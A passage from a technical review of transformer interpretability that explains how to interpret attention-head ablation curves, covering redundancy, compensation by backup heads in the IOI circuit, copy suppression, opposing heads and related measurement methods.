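The "eat" circuit passes both tests fairly well. For "mirror", three neurons are almost enough on their own, but the model still gives the word a probability of 90.4% without them. Korznikov and colleagues infer that other pathways support the same word. "Read" shows a weaker version of the pattern, with 59.6% of the original probability remaining.

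Measuring the effects in log-odds changes the comparison. Ablating the three "mirror" neurons lowers the log-odds by 4.7, nearly as much as ablating the whole "eat" circuit. The probability barely moves only because it started so close to 1. In log-odds, the "read" prediction depends least on its circuit.

The case for redundancy in "mirror" still holds. Keeping only the three neurons lowers the log-odds by 3.7. Together with the loss from removing them, that makes 8.4. Zeroing every MLP neuron lowers the log-odds by more than that if the word's probability falls below about 18%, which seems very likely. But removing the circuit does affect the prediction. Each circuit comes from a single prompt, and neurons may behave differently from heads.

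Jain and colleagues found a similar contrast when they studied sycophancy using directions in the residual stream. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift towards approval-seeking responses and 86% of the shift towards harmony-seeking ones, but only 40% of the shift towards conflict avoidance. Removing such directions had less than 7% of the effect on the model's predictions that zeroing the whole layer had, after subtracting the effect of random directions. They attribute this to redundancy. But they removed the directions only at one layer and at the last token, so later layers could still get the information from earlier positions. An incomplete ablation can also flatten a curve, and the researcher should rule it out before looking for backup routes.

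### Tests that separate the explanations

For a head in a flat stretch of the curve, the four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Plot the logit difference | Remove this head alone | Keep this head and remove its peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head does not matter | Still flat | No harm | Behaviour lost |
| The score is at its floor or ceiling | Harm appears | Varies | Varies |
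| The head is in a broken chain | Still flat | Large harm | Behaviour lost |
| The head is redundant | Flat while a substitute remains | Little harm | Behaviour survives |

Changing the score should come first because it needs no new ablations if the researcher saved the logits. For a task with many possible answers, log-odds can replace a logit difference.

If the curve stays flat, the next step is to ablate heads together. Testing every pair takes 325 runs for the 26 IOI heads but 10,296 for all the heads in GPT-2 small, so on larger models it makes sense to test only heads with similar attention patterns or in neighbouring layers. Ablating pairs can't reveal a behaviour that any one of three heads can carry, because one head always remains. Wang's results suggest that ablating whole groups can reveal it, provided that the researcher compares them with random groups of the same size.

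Re-ranking after each removal is a less compute-intensive way to find heads whose importance depends on which others have already been removed. Senthil Kumar compared re-ranking edges after every cut with ranking them once and cutting straight to the same size. For the smallest circuits, with up to 16 edges, median accuracy was 96.5% with re-ranking after every cut, 45.0% with ranking in five stages, and 2.6% with a single ranking. Re-ranking after every cut also allowed more retraining between cuts, so ranking may account for only part of the gap. Above 200 edges, ranking in five stages did as well as re-ranking after every cut.

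The most direct test of redundancy is to keep one head and remove its peers. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a two-layer attention-only transformer. Each input contained two labeled images, then a third image from one of the same two classes for the model to label. Labels changed between inputs, so the model had to copy the answer from the input. It was right 99.99% of the time.

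All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, and removing any other head made almost no difference. By that test, seven of the eight heads look irrelevant. Singh and colleagues then removed all the second-layer heads but one. Accuracy was about 98% with only the strongest head left, and it was also high with several of the others. The more strongly the remaining head attended to the correct label, the higher the accuracy.

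Without the strongest head, the other seven together also reached about 98% accuracy. If removing all eight left the model guessing between the two labels in the input, accuracy would fall by about 50 points, compared with a total of roughly 4 points for the two partial removals, a ratio of about 12. Singh and colleagues call the heads additive, meaning that they all contribute to the answer, but the heads behave like substitutes when measured by accuracy. The researchers warn that removal tests alone can lead people to dismiss components that do perform the function.

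Spare heads can evidently arise even when a task doesn't need them. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one second-layer head active, it learned the task whichever head they chose, though more slowly.

A keep-one test takes one run per head, so it needs fewer runs than testing every pair, and it works however many substitutes there are. The main difficulty is choosing which heads to treat as peers. Singh and colleagues left the first layer intact, which preserved the previous-token heads that the induction heads depend on. Had they removed those as well, every induction head would have failed alone, and a set of substitutes would have looked like a chain. The test also shows only what a head can do after its peers are removed, which may be more than it does in the intact model.

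## When other heads compensate

In compensation, which many papers call self-repair, the remaining components contribute differently after an ablation, and this offsets part of the harm. A model can also keep a behaviour without any such change if either of two heads is enough to produce it and only one is removed. A removal curve can look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes further measurements.

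### The backup name movers in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues came across compensation while checking whether they had missed any name mover heads. When they mean-ablated all three known name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only about 5%.

They then measured each remaining head's direct effect on the logits. They replaced the head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along routes to the logits that pass through no other attention head. Several heads that had contributed little before the ablation were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues kept eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers.

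Of the eight heads, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mainly copies the repeated name, and one attends to the repeated name's second occurrence and writes against that name. The negative name movers opposed the correct answer less after the ablation.

Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7 (layer 9, heads 0 and 7, counting from zero), cannot compensate in the strict sense, because removing the name movers cannot change what they write. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer, where all heads read the same residual stream, and name mover 10.0 is in a later layer. The two backup heads may still be redundant with the name movers, and the model's final normalisation step may rescale their contribution.

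Wang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the backups might result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so may favour models that can do without any one part.

### The Hydra effect and later explanations

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B. They also described late MLP blocks that lower the logit of the model's top choice.

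In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) identified normalisation as one cause of compensation. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a component reads it. If removing a head shrinks the stream from a size of 10 to 8, the rescaling makes everything that remains 25% larger. Another cause is a small number of late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less once it is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

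These studies compared an intact model with one in which a component had been fully replaced, so they cannot show whether the other components responded gradually as the signal weakened or only once it was lost. Two papers from 2026 take different positions on this.

### Conditional co-ablation step by step

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backups as dormant heads that become important when the primary heads fail. Its method finds them by measuring every head twice:

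1. Choose the primary heads, which for IOI are the three name movers.
2. In the intact model, ablate each other head alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate all the primary heads together and record the new logits.
4. With the primary heads still ablated, ablate each other head in turn and record the further change in the logits.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the heads by this growth.

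The method measures size over the whole vocabulary. If cᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model and c̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities, the size is

V = p₁(c₁ − c̄)² + p₂(c₂ − c̄)² + …

The measure is the variance of the logit changes. It is zero if every logit moves by the same amount, which leaves the predictions unchanged. It doesn't require a correct answer, so it can be used on unlabelled text. With three primary heads and 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, the calculation takes 283 runs after the intact run.

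Subtracting the intact effect matters because some heads are important in both conditions. Such a head can have a large effect in step 4 without having become more important.

The paper also proves that measuring one head at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup head from an irrelevant one. Its example is equivalent to the redundant pair described earlier, in which head B has no effect until head A is removed. But B's output never changes, so a head's effect can grow after another head is removed even when the two are merely redundant. Showing that a head compensates requires evidence that its output changed.

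### How well the method finds the backups

The main test was whether the eight backup heads from 2022 would rank near the top. ROC-AUC measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Individual effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
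| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

A score of 0.941 means that the average backup ranks below about eight of the 133 other heads. Only four of the eight backups reached the top eight places. The ranking therefore narrows the search well, but researchers still have to test the top-ranked heads.

The result depends on removing the right primary heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in harm to the task, change in the logits and depth. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of about 0.40. General damage of the same size therefore does not make the backup heads stand out.

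The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 overstates the advantage of ablation over measuring the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varies with that of the name movers scored 0.93 without any ablation. Ranking them by attention to the correct name scored 0.96, although this requires knowing what a name mover does. Neither result contradicts the proof, which covers only scores computed from one head at a time, but they show that the intact model contains enough information to find most of these backups.

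The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by their effects after removing the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore built another reference set from the intact model alone. It contained five heads that attended to and copied names but contributed little to the answer. Growth scored 0.983 on this set and individual effect scored 0.444. The result for growth is reassuring, but the low score for individual effect is less informative because weak contributors tend to rank low on that measure.

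The advantage was smaller outside IOI. In eight other models, the researchers removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by each method, and measured the total harm. Averaged across model families, the harm was 6.7 times as large with the ten heads that had the largest growth as with ten random heads, and 6.9 times as large with ten heads chosen by a gradient-based score in the intact model. Most of both averages came from one model, Qwen2.5 7B, where the ratio was about 22 for each method. Measuring heads twice worked well on IOI, but these results do not show that it is generally better than rankings that need less computation.

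### How much the backup heads offset

The harm from removing one group of heads depends strongly on whether the other group is also removed. The next table gives the harm in logits, measured from an intact logit difference of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of individual effects | Joint harm | Additivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
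| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Each group looks nearly additive when removed alone. The interaction appears only when both groups are removed, which does 1.9 times as much harm as the sum of their separate effects. The harm from removing the backups is 0.30 logits when the name movers are present and 1.02 logits when they are absent.

The ratio alone is consistent with plain redundancy, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* also measured the direct contribution of each group of heads. A head's direct contribution is the amount its output adds to the correct name's logit minus the amount it adds to the other name's.

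| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

(These contributions do not add up to the logit difference because other parts of the model also write to the output.)

The backups' contribution roughly triples, which could not happen if they were redundant but unchanged by the ablation. But a transfer from name movers to backups accounts for only about half of the offsetting change. The rest comes from the other 133 heads, including the negative name movers, whose negative effect also weakened in the 2022 experiment.

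A freezing experiment leads to a similar conclusion. The researchers removed the name movers and held eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. If the heads were redundant but unchanged, freezing them would do no harm.

| Heads frozen | Further harm | Backups from the 2022 list among them |
|---|---|---|
| The eight backups | 0.57 | 8 |
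| Top eight by growth | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by gradient-based score | 1.36 | 0 |
| Top eight by co-varying output | 1.97 | 3 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 (standard deviation 0.37) | 0.25 on average |

The backup heads compensate, since preventing their response lowers the score by 0.57 logits. Freezing eight heads that are not on the 2022 list of backups lowers it by more than twice as much, so the list evidently omits many of the heads whose changes help preserve the score.

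Normalisation explains only a small part of the backups' growth. When the researchers fixed the rescaling factors at their intact values, the backups kept 81% of their growth. The ROC-AUC rose to 0.983, because other heads' growth fell by more.

### Why the loss was 5% in one study and 11% in another

A drop of 0.28 from 2.57 is 11%, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported for the same three heads. Neither paper explains the difference, but two choices probably contribute.

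One difference is that Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* used zero ablation. Zero ablation also removes each head's average output, so it should do more harm.

The other possible cause is the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, and the later study used one. The intact logit difference, measured before any ablation, was 3.56 in the first case and 2.57 in the second, so the prompts certainly affect the score, and they may also affect how well other heads compensate. In absolute terms, the two losses are about 0.18 and 0.28 logits. Running both kinds of ablation on both sets of prompts would separate the two causes.

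### A dose axis for one component

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that appear to compensate for an ablation already respond to the ablated component in the intact model. In their view, ablation reveals this response by changing what the components respond to, and does not switch compensation on.

Testing this requires control over how much of a signal the intervention removes. Their scale, introduced earlier, runs from +1 for a component's activation on the original prompt to −1 for its activation on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. If these activations are a and a′, their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast between them is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the activation to any value v then gives a dose of

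λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Lower values of λ mean a stronger intervention, the reverse of the doses used so far.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging whether a factual statement was true. In each model, they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons. Switching the core to its partner value removed between 53% and 57% of the model's total preference for the correct verdict.

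They then measured how other components contributed at each dose. They set the core to λ, recorded the model's margin for the correct verdict, and replaced a later component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core was set to the mirror-image dose. The component's contribution, E(λ), is the resulting fall in the margin. It is positive if the component supports the verdict at that dose and negative if the component opposes it.

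Their proposed law is a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

"Own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. As the core's signal weakens, the component's contribution rises if γ is negative, making it a counterweight, and falls if γ is positive, making it a relay.

One neuron in Gemma 2 9B has own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73 on true statements. The line gives a contribution of −1.06 logits in the intact model, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 when the core carries the opposite signal. Comparing only the two ends would show the neuron opposing the verdict before the intervention and supporting it afterwards. The neuron would seem to have changed roles, although the same straight line describes its contribution throughout.

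A counterweight can support the answer in the intact model. With invented values of own = 0.10 and γ = −0.06, its contribution is +0.04 in the intact model and +0.10 at the midpoint. The IOI backups could therefore be counterweights even though together they support the correct name before ablation.

### How well a straight line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the core can influence. A direction is a fixed pattern that a small part of the model, usually one neuron, adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other components.

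Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether each direction's response to the core is a straight line, which can't be inferred from the count of 68 responding directions. They fitted lines to the results at λ = 1, 0 and −1, allowing true and false statements to have different values of "own", and then predicted the results at λ = 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range.

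Because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, many smooth curves would predict them well. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments reduced the squared error about fourfold, and a quadratic curve reduced it about sixfold, so the responses do curve slightly. Beyond λ = −1 they level off, and the line no longer predicts them. Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for |λ| ≤ 1.

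They also found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contributions they examined. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's findings, because swapping in the activation from a partner prompt need not shrink the residual stream the way removing a component can.

Differences in dose may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported. With resample ablation, each randomly chosen donor text gives a different dose. If half the donor texts have the same answer as the prompt and half have the opposite one, some draws barely disturb the signal and others reverse it. The apparent compensation would then vary even if every component had a fixed γ. Ahmad and colleagues derived this explanation from their law and did not reanalyse the earlier data.

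### The same law on the IOI heads

IOI is a useful independent test because other researchers chose the task, the model and most of the heads. Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names to make partner prompts. Ten of the heads they examined are in later layers, where the core can influence them.

| Head | Role in the 2022 study | γ | Follows the law |
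|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Not among the eight backups | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

Seven of the ten heads follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. (Ahmad and colleagues label head 11.6 a backup, but Wang and colleagues do not list it as one.) A negative name mover has by far the largest slope, which fits the finding that much of the compensation comes from outside the backup group.

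The evidence is weaker for the backups themselves, since only four of the original eight follow the law. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 do not respond measurably to the core, although they are among the four that most resemble name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also uses head 10.6 as its example of a dormant backup, and reports that the head's direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after all three name movers are removed.

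The two results may be compatible. Ahmad and colleagues left name mover 10.0 free to respond, and they swapped activations, whereas the other study zeroed them. Their results also depend on how they define the reference condition. Under the definition they used for the factual task, all ten heads pass, but the lines predict new doses less accurately. Head 10.6 is therefore not firm evidence for either side.

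The model's weights suggest how the response might work. In each later head, the query determines what the head looks for, the keys determine which positions match, and the values determine what it copies. Across the ten heads, the strength of γ rose with the alignment between the core's output and the query weights (rank correlation 0.82). The correlations for keys and values were weakly negative and not significant. Plausibly, where later heads attend depends on whether the name movers have written "Mary" at the final position, and some heads attend more to the name in the prompt when it has not been written. This interpretation is tentative because it rests on only ten heads.

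### Testing the two accounts with partial removal

*Conditional Co-Ablation* weakens the name movers in stages, from α = 0 (intact) to α = 1 (removed), which can help test two accounts of how the backup heads compensate. If the backups switch on only after the name movers fail, their importance should stay level at low doses and then jump. If they respond in proportion to the lost signal, their importance should rise evenly.

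The law of Ahmad and colleagues also predicts a linear rise on this scale. In the earlier example of a component with activations of 6 and 2, multiplying by 1 − α gives a dose of λ = 1 − 3α, so a response that is linear in λ is also linear in α. The slope differs between prompts, but the average of linear responses is still linear. In this example, the dose passes λ = −1 at α = 2/3, after which the response might level off.

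| α | Logit difference | Harm | Extra harm from also ablating a backup | Size of backup output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.583 | 0 | 0.047 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 2.502 | 0.081 | 0.062 | 1.038 |
| 0.50 | 2.441 | 0.142 | 0.076 | 1.077 |
| 0.75 | 2.398 | 0.185 | 0.090 | 1.114 |
| 1 | 2.357 | 0.226 | 0.104 | 1.150 |

The extra harm rises by 0.015, 0.014, 0.014 and 0.014 in successive steps. The size of the backups' outputs, relative to the intact model, rises almost as evenly. Matched random heads show no such increase. Nothing suggests a threshold. The backups already matter a little at α = 0, so they are not completely dormant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* concludes that the response is graded. The pattern favours the account of Ahmad and colleagues, but this is an inference from these numbers, since neither paper tested the other's claim on them.

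The name movers contribute 2.52 logits directly, so weakening them by a quarter should lower the score by about 0.63. The harm column shows a drop of only 0.081, so the rest of the model offsets about 87% of the loss. At full removal, it offsets about 91%. Because this share is nearly constant from the smallest dose onward, the compensation is hard to describe as a response to failure. This rough calculation assumes that the name movers' direct contributions shrink in proportion to α, which is only approximately true because name mover 10.0 also responds to the other two.

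The extra harm appears to be an average over the eight heads, since eight times 0.047 is 0.38, close to the sum of the backups' individual effects. This average could still hide thresholds, because it could rise in even steps if each head switched on abruptly at a different dose. The heads do not all behave alike, since 9.0 and 9.7 cannot change their outputs. A single head could also have a different threshold on each prompt.

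A graded response is also less distinctive than it seems, because any smooth response looks nearly straight over a small enough range, and the average backup output grows by only 15%. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out heads that are inactive in the intact model and switch on after an ablation.

Plotting each backup head separately, prompt by prompt, would be a better test. Researchers could also look for the response without ablation. If a backup head responds to the name movers even in the intact model, it should contribute more on prompts where they write less, after controlling for other differences between the prompts.

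The disagreement affects what belongs in a description of the intact circuit. The description can omit the backup heads if they are dormant in normal operation, but if they respond all the time, it has to include the name movers' influence on later heads, because that influence affects the score on every prompt.

### Reading a removal curve when heads compensate

Compensation and redundancy predict the same removal curve. If the three name movers were removed first, the curve in *Conditional Co-Ablation* would reach only 0.28 logits, then 1.30 after the eight backups were removed too. Each backup would add 0.13 logits on average, nearly three times the backups' effects when removed individually. A curve that steepens after a slow start is therefore a reason to look for compensation or redundancy.

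A test that stopped after removing three heads could easily make the name movers look like a minor part of the circuit, even though they write the answer. Removing three random heads raised the score by 0.15 logits on average, but removing some random sets lowered it as much as removing the name movers did. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 1.31 logits, almost five times as much as removing the name movers.

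The researcher can extend such a curve by measuring growth on the discovery prompts, adding the heads with the largest growth to the removal order, and testing the longer order on held-out prompts. For each random primary set in the baseline, the researcher should select additional heads by growth in the same way. Heads selected for high growth are likely to be harmful to remove whatever the primary set was, so comparing them with purely random heads would exaggerate selectivity. This selection takes about 283 runs per set on GPT-2 small, so 19 random sets are feasible.

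Growth should also be checked against the task score, because it measures changes in the predictions for every token. In the IOI experiments, less than 1% of each backup head's measured effect lay along the difference between the two names' logits. A head could therefore rank highly for changes that have little to do with choosing the right name.

To separate compensation from redundancy, the researcher can measure the dose-response curve again with the suspected backup heads frozen at their outputs from the intact model. Any additional harm comes from preventing these heads from responding to the ablation. If the two curves coincide, the heads may still be redundant, but changes in their outputs do not protect the score.

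Freezing every later head would hide most of the harm from removing the S-inhibition heads, because they affect the answer mainly through the name movers, which would keep their normal output if frozen. The frozen group should contain only heads that could replace the removed ones, and it should be chosen before measuring the held-out curve.

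## When removal improves the behaviour

A removal curve reverses direction when removing another head improves the model's performance, making the marginal harm negative. That head may be an opposing head, which works against the behaviour in the intact model, or it may have helped in the intact model and become harmful only after the earlier removals. An earlier ablation may also have given later layers input they never normally receive, so that removing one of the affected heads repairs some of the damage. Or the improvement may be noise from the choice of prompts.

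### Name movers and negative name movers in both orders

The two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10, clearly oppose the behaviour. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) measured the effect of removing these two heads with and without the three name movers, using 128 pairs of names in each of eight prompt forms.

Mean ablation of the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304. Mean ablation of the two negative name movers raised it by 2.270. If these effects were independent, removing all five heads would raise the score by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136. In terms of harm, the interaction is

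−0.136 − 0.304 − (−2.270) = 1.830 logits,

with a 95% interval from 1.569 to 2.076.

These numbers give two short removal curves. Ranking the groups by signed effect puts the name movers first, while ranking by absolute effect puts the negative name movers first. The table shows harm in logits. Erramilli also used zero ablation, with results in the last two rows.

| Ablation | Order of removal | Intact | One group removed | Both groups removed |
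|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Name movers first (signed effect) | 0 | 0.304 | −0.136 |
| Mean | Negative name movers first (absolute effect) | 0 | −2.270 | −0.136 |
| Zero | Name movers first (signed effect) | 0 | −0.115 | −0.769 |
| Zero | Negative name movers first (absolute effect) | 0 | −2.335 | −0.769 |

Under mean ablation, the curve for the signed order rises slightly and then falls by 0.440. The curve for the absolute order falls by 2.270 and then rises by 2.134. Neither curve is monotone, and both end at the same point. The downward share is slightly worse for the signed order (59% against 52%) because its curve rises so little. The largest drop is a better measure of the difference, since it is about five times as large in the absolute order.

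The benefit of removing the negative name movers shrinks from 2.270 to 0.440 logits once the name movers are gone. The same interaction makes the name movers look less important while the negative name movers are in place. Removing the name movers lowers performance by 0.304 logits in that case, compared with 2.134 when the negative name movers have already been removed.

Under zero ablation, removing the name movers slightly improves the score (−0.115, derived from Erramilli's other results), but removing them after the negative name movers are gone does 1.566 logits of harm. The negative sign is uncertain because the value is close to zero and has no published interval. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found 0.28 logits of harm from zeroing the same three heads on other prompts. Even so, a researcher who ranked heads by individual effect could easily place the name movers among the opposing heads.

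### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain why a trained model would contain heads that lower the right answer. They studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mostly does one job, in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends to that earlier appearance.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

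After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for example, earlier layers favour "Adobe" again. Lowering that logit helps the model predict "passwords".

The head's weights fit this description. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head's query matches that same token best. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token lowers its logit enough to place it among the ten most suppressed tokens. McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except these three steps, and the reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's predictions. The researchers do not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

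On average, head 10.7 improves the model's predictions on web text. It hurts performance on IOI because it suppresses the name that earlier heads are copying, which is the correct answer in that task. Wang and colleagues had guessed that negative name movers help the model hedge against confident mistakes, and copy suppression is a specific way of doing that.

The negative name movers suppress the prediction of "Mary", which is strong while the name movers write that name. Without the name movers there is much less to suppress, so removing the negative name movers brings little benefit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation after the name movers are removed to this reduced suppression. Some suppression probably remains because other heads still write the name.

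The two negative name movers may not contribute equally. Ahmad and colleagues found that head 10.7 responded strongly to name movers 9.6 and 9.9, while head 11.10 showed no clear response. Erramilli always reports the pair together, so much of the interaction could come from one head.

### Predicting the effect of new removals

An interaction measured by removing whole groups might matter little when researchers remove only a few heads from each. Erramilli therefore tested whether the interaction helps predict the effects of other removals. The experiment used 240 combinations of name movers, backups and negative name movers, including the intact model, on one prompt template with 256 pairs of names.

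The simplest model added up a separate effect for each group. Each effect could vary in any way with the number of heads removed, so removing four backups could do more than twice the harm of removing two. But in this model, removing a negative name mover helped by the same amount whether or not the name movers were present. The model was wrong by an average of 0.386 logits on combinations not used to fit it.

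Erramilli then added the product

(name movers removed / 3) × (negative name movers removed / 2).

This one term reduced the average error by about a third, to 0.259 logits, and raised the share of variance explained from 75% to 89%. A similar term for name movers and backups reduced the error only to 0.377, and one for backups and negative name movers made no difference. Using all three terms reduced the error to 0.236.

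The interaction between name movers and backups is large when both groups are completely removed, about 1.08 logits under mean ablation. Few of the tested combinations come close to that condition, so the weak result for this pair does not mean that backups are unimportant. The comparison also depends on which combinations the experiment includes, and Erramilli deliberately included more with at least two name movers removed.

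Researchers cannot predict the effect of removing supporting and opposing heads together by adding their separate removal curves, so they have to measure at least some combinations of the two.

### Opposition depends on the score

A head that opposes one measure of behaviour may support another. In the naming-shortcut experiment, Khan and colleagues also removed the ten lowest-ranked heads, which worked most strongly against the shortcut. The shortcut rate on held-out questions rose from 75.0% to 82.5%, compared with 73.6% after removing ten random heads. The rise amounts to 12 of 160 questions, and the two 95% intervals overlap, so the evidence is only suggestive.

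The rest of the study also makes this plausible. The marker in front of each option reads both the option's name and its description. When Khan and colleagues blocked the markers from reading the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the shortcut rate rose to 90.6%. Some of the ten heads may therefore carry information from the descriptions, which would make them opposing heads for the shortcut and supporting heads for the correct answer.

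*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in a binary classifier. Removing the six heads with the most influence on correct positive answers reduced correct positives by 257 and increased correct negatives by 50. The classifier's overall score fell, so the heads count as supporting heads by that measure, but they count as opposing heads if the score is the number of correct negatives.

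*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves that training can produce this pattern in a simplified model with three heads and three features. Each feature ends up in one head at random. With probability 4/9, one particular feature is the only feature in its head. Deleting that head then damages task B about three times as much as it improves task A.

### Facilitating, interfering and irrelevant heads

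*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to look for opposing heads without removing them one at a time. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. It then adjusts all the gates together, keeping the model's weights fixed, to raise the probability of the correct text.

A gate can finish near 1 because the head helps or because the gate's value makes no difference. To tell these cases apart, Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice from the same starting point. One fit pushes every gate gently towards 1, giving a value G⁺, and the other pushes them towards 0, giving G⁻.

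| Type of head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | No change |

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models on mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions, with ten runs per combination. They then removed heads cumulatively in order of each score. The probability of the correct text fell as they removed facilitating heads, barely changed for irrelevant ones, and rose for interfering ones until none were left. These curves start from a model with the G⁺ gates already applied, so they do not show that the same removals would help the intact model.

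The labels also change between runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model on syntax, 59.2% of heads were labelled interfering in at least one of the ten runs, but none in all ten. 68.5% were labelled facilitating at least once. These shares add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads received both labels.

Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, much as the IOI results suggest. Redundancy could explain why a head is facilitating in one run and irrelevant in another, because the fit may keep either of two heads that can substitute for each other. Redundancy less easily explains a change from facilitating to interfering, though some of those changes could be noise in the fitting. A single run of causal head gating is therefore not enough to label a head as opposing, but it can suggest candidates, which should then be tested by removing them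 from the intact model.

### Reversals caused by zeroing or noise

Zero ablation can make a later removal look beneficial. Suppose zeroing head A causes 1.0 logits of harm, of which 0.4 comes from head B producing bad output on input it never received in training. Removing B as well eliminates that 0.4 but adds 0.1 because B's normal contribution is gone, so total harm falls to 0.7. With a less disruptive replacement for A, harm might be 0.6 before B is removed and 0.7 after, and removing B would no longer look beneficial.

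An experiment by Erramilli shows how misleading such a state can be. It used a transformer compiled from a program, so the function of each internal coordinate was known. Two coordinates recorded whether the program had detected a pattern, one for "true" and one for "false". Setting both to zero created a combination that never occurs in normal operation. The output then fitted the correct answers worse than a constant guess, with an R² of −0.51. Erramilli attributes the poor fit to the ablation and warns against concluding that the detector is harmful.

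Some published reversals have no clear cause. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing a few heads with extreme SHAP values, which estimate how strongly each head pushes a prediction up or down, increased the number of correct predictions by up to 271 in a 15-billion-parameter model. Zeroing more heads made performance collapse. The paper suggests that competing circuits interfere with each other until only one is left, and that performance fails when that one is removed. Opposing heads alone don't easily explain the gains, because zeroing the most positive heads and zeroing the most negative heads both helped. The paper calls for more research, and a second ablation method would be a sensible place to start.

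Sampling noise is harder to rule out by inspection. In Khan and colleagues' test with randomly shuffled names, harm fell by six of the 80 questions when the number of heads removed rose from 20 to 80. If only six answers changed, all in the same direction, a sign test gives p = 0.03. If 20 changed one way and 14 the other, the net change is the same but p is about 0.39. The published rates do not distinguish these cases, so the researcher needs the answers to individual questions.

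### Finding the cause of a reversal

The first step is to find which removal made harm fall, by testing any head counts skipped around it. Signed order puts heads that oppose the behaviour last, so an early fall is more likely than a late one to involve a head that helped in the intact model.

The researcher then compares the head's individual effect with its marginal harm at that step, and measures the marginal harm again with another replacement value and on new prompts. Each remeasurement takes only two runs, one before and one after the head's removal. The causes predict different results:

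| Cause | Individual effect | Marginal harm with another ablation method | Marginal harm on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing head | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Sign change after earlier removals | Positive | Negative | Negative |
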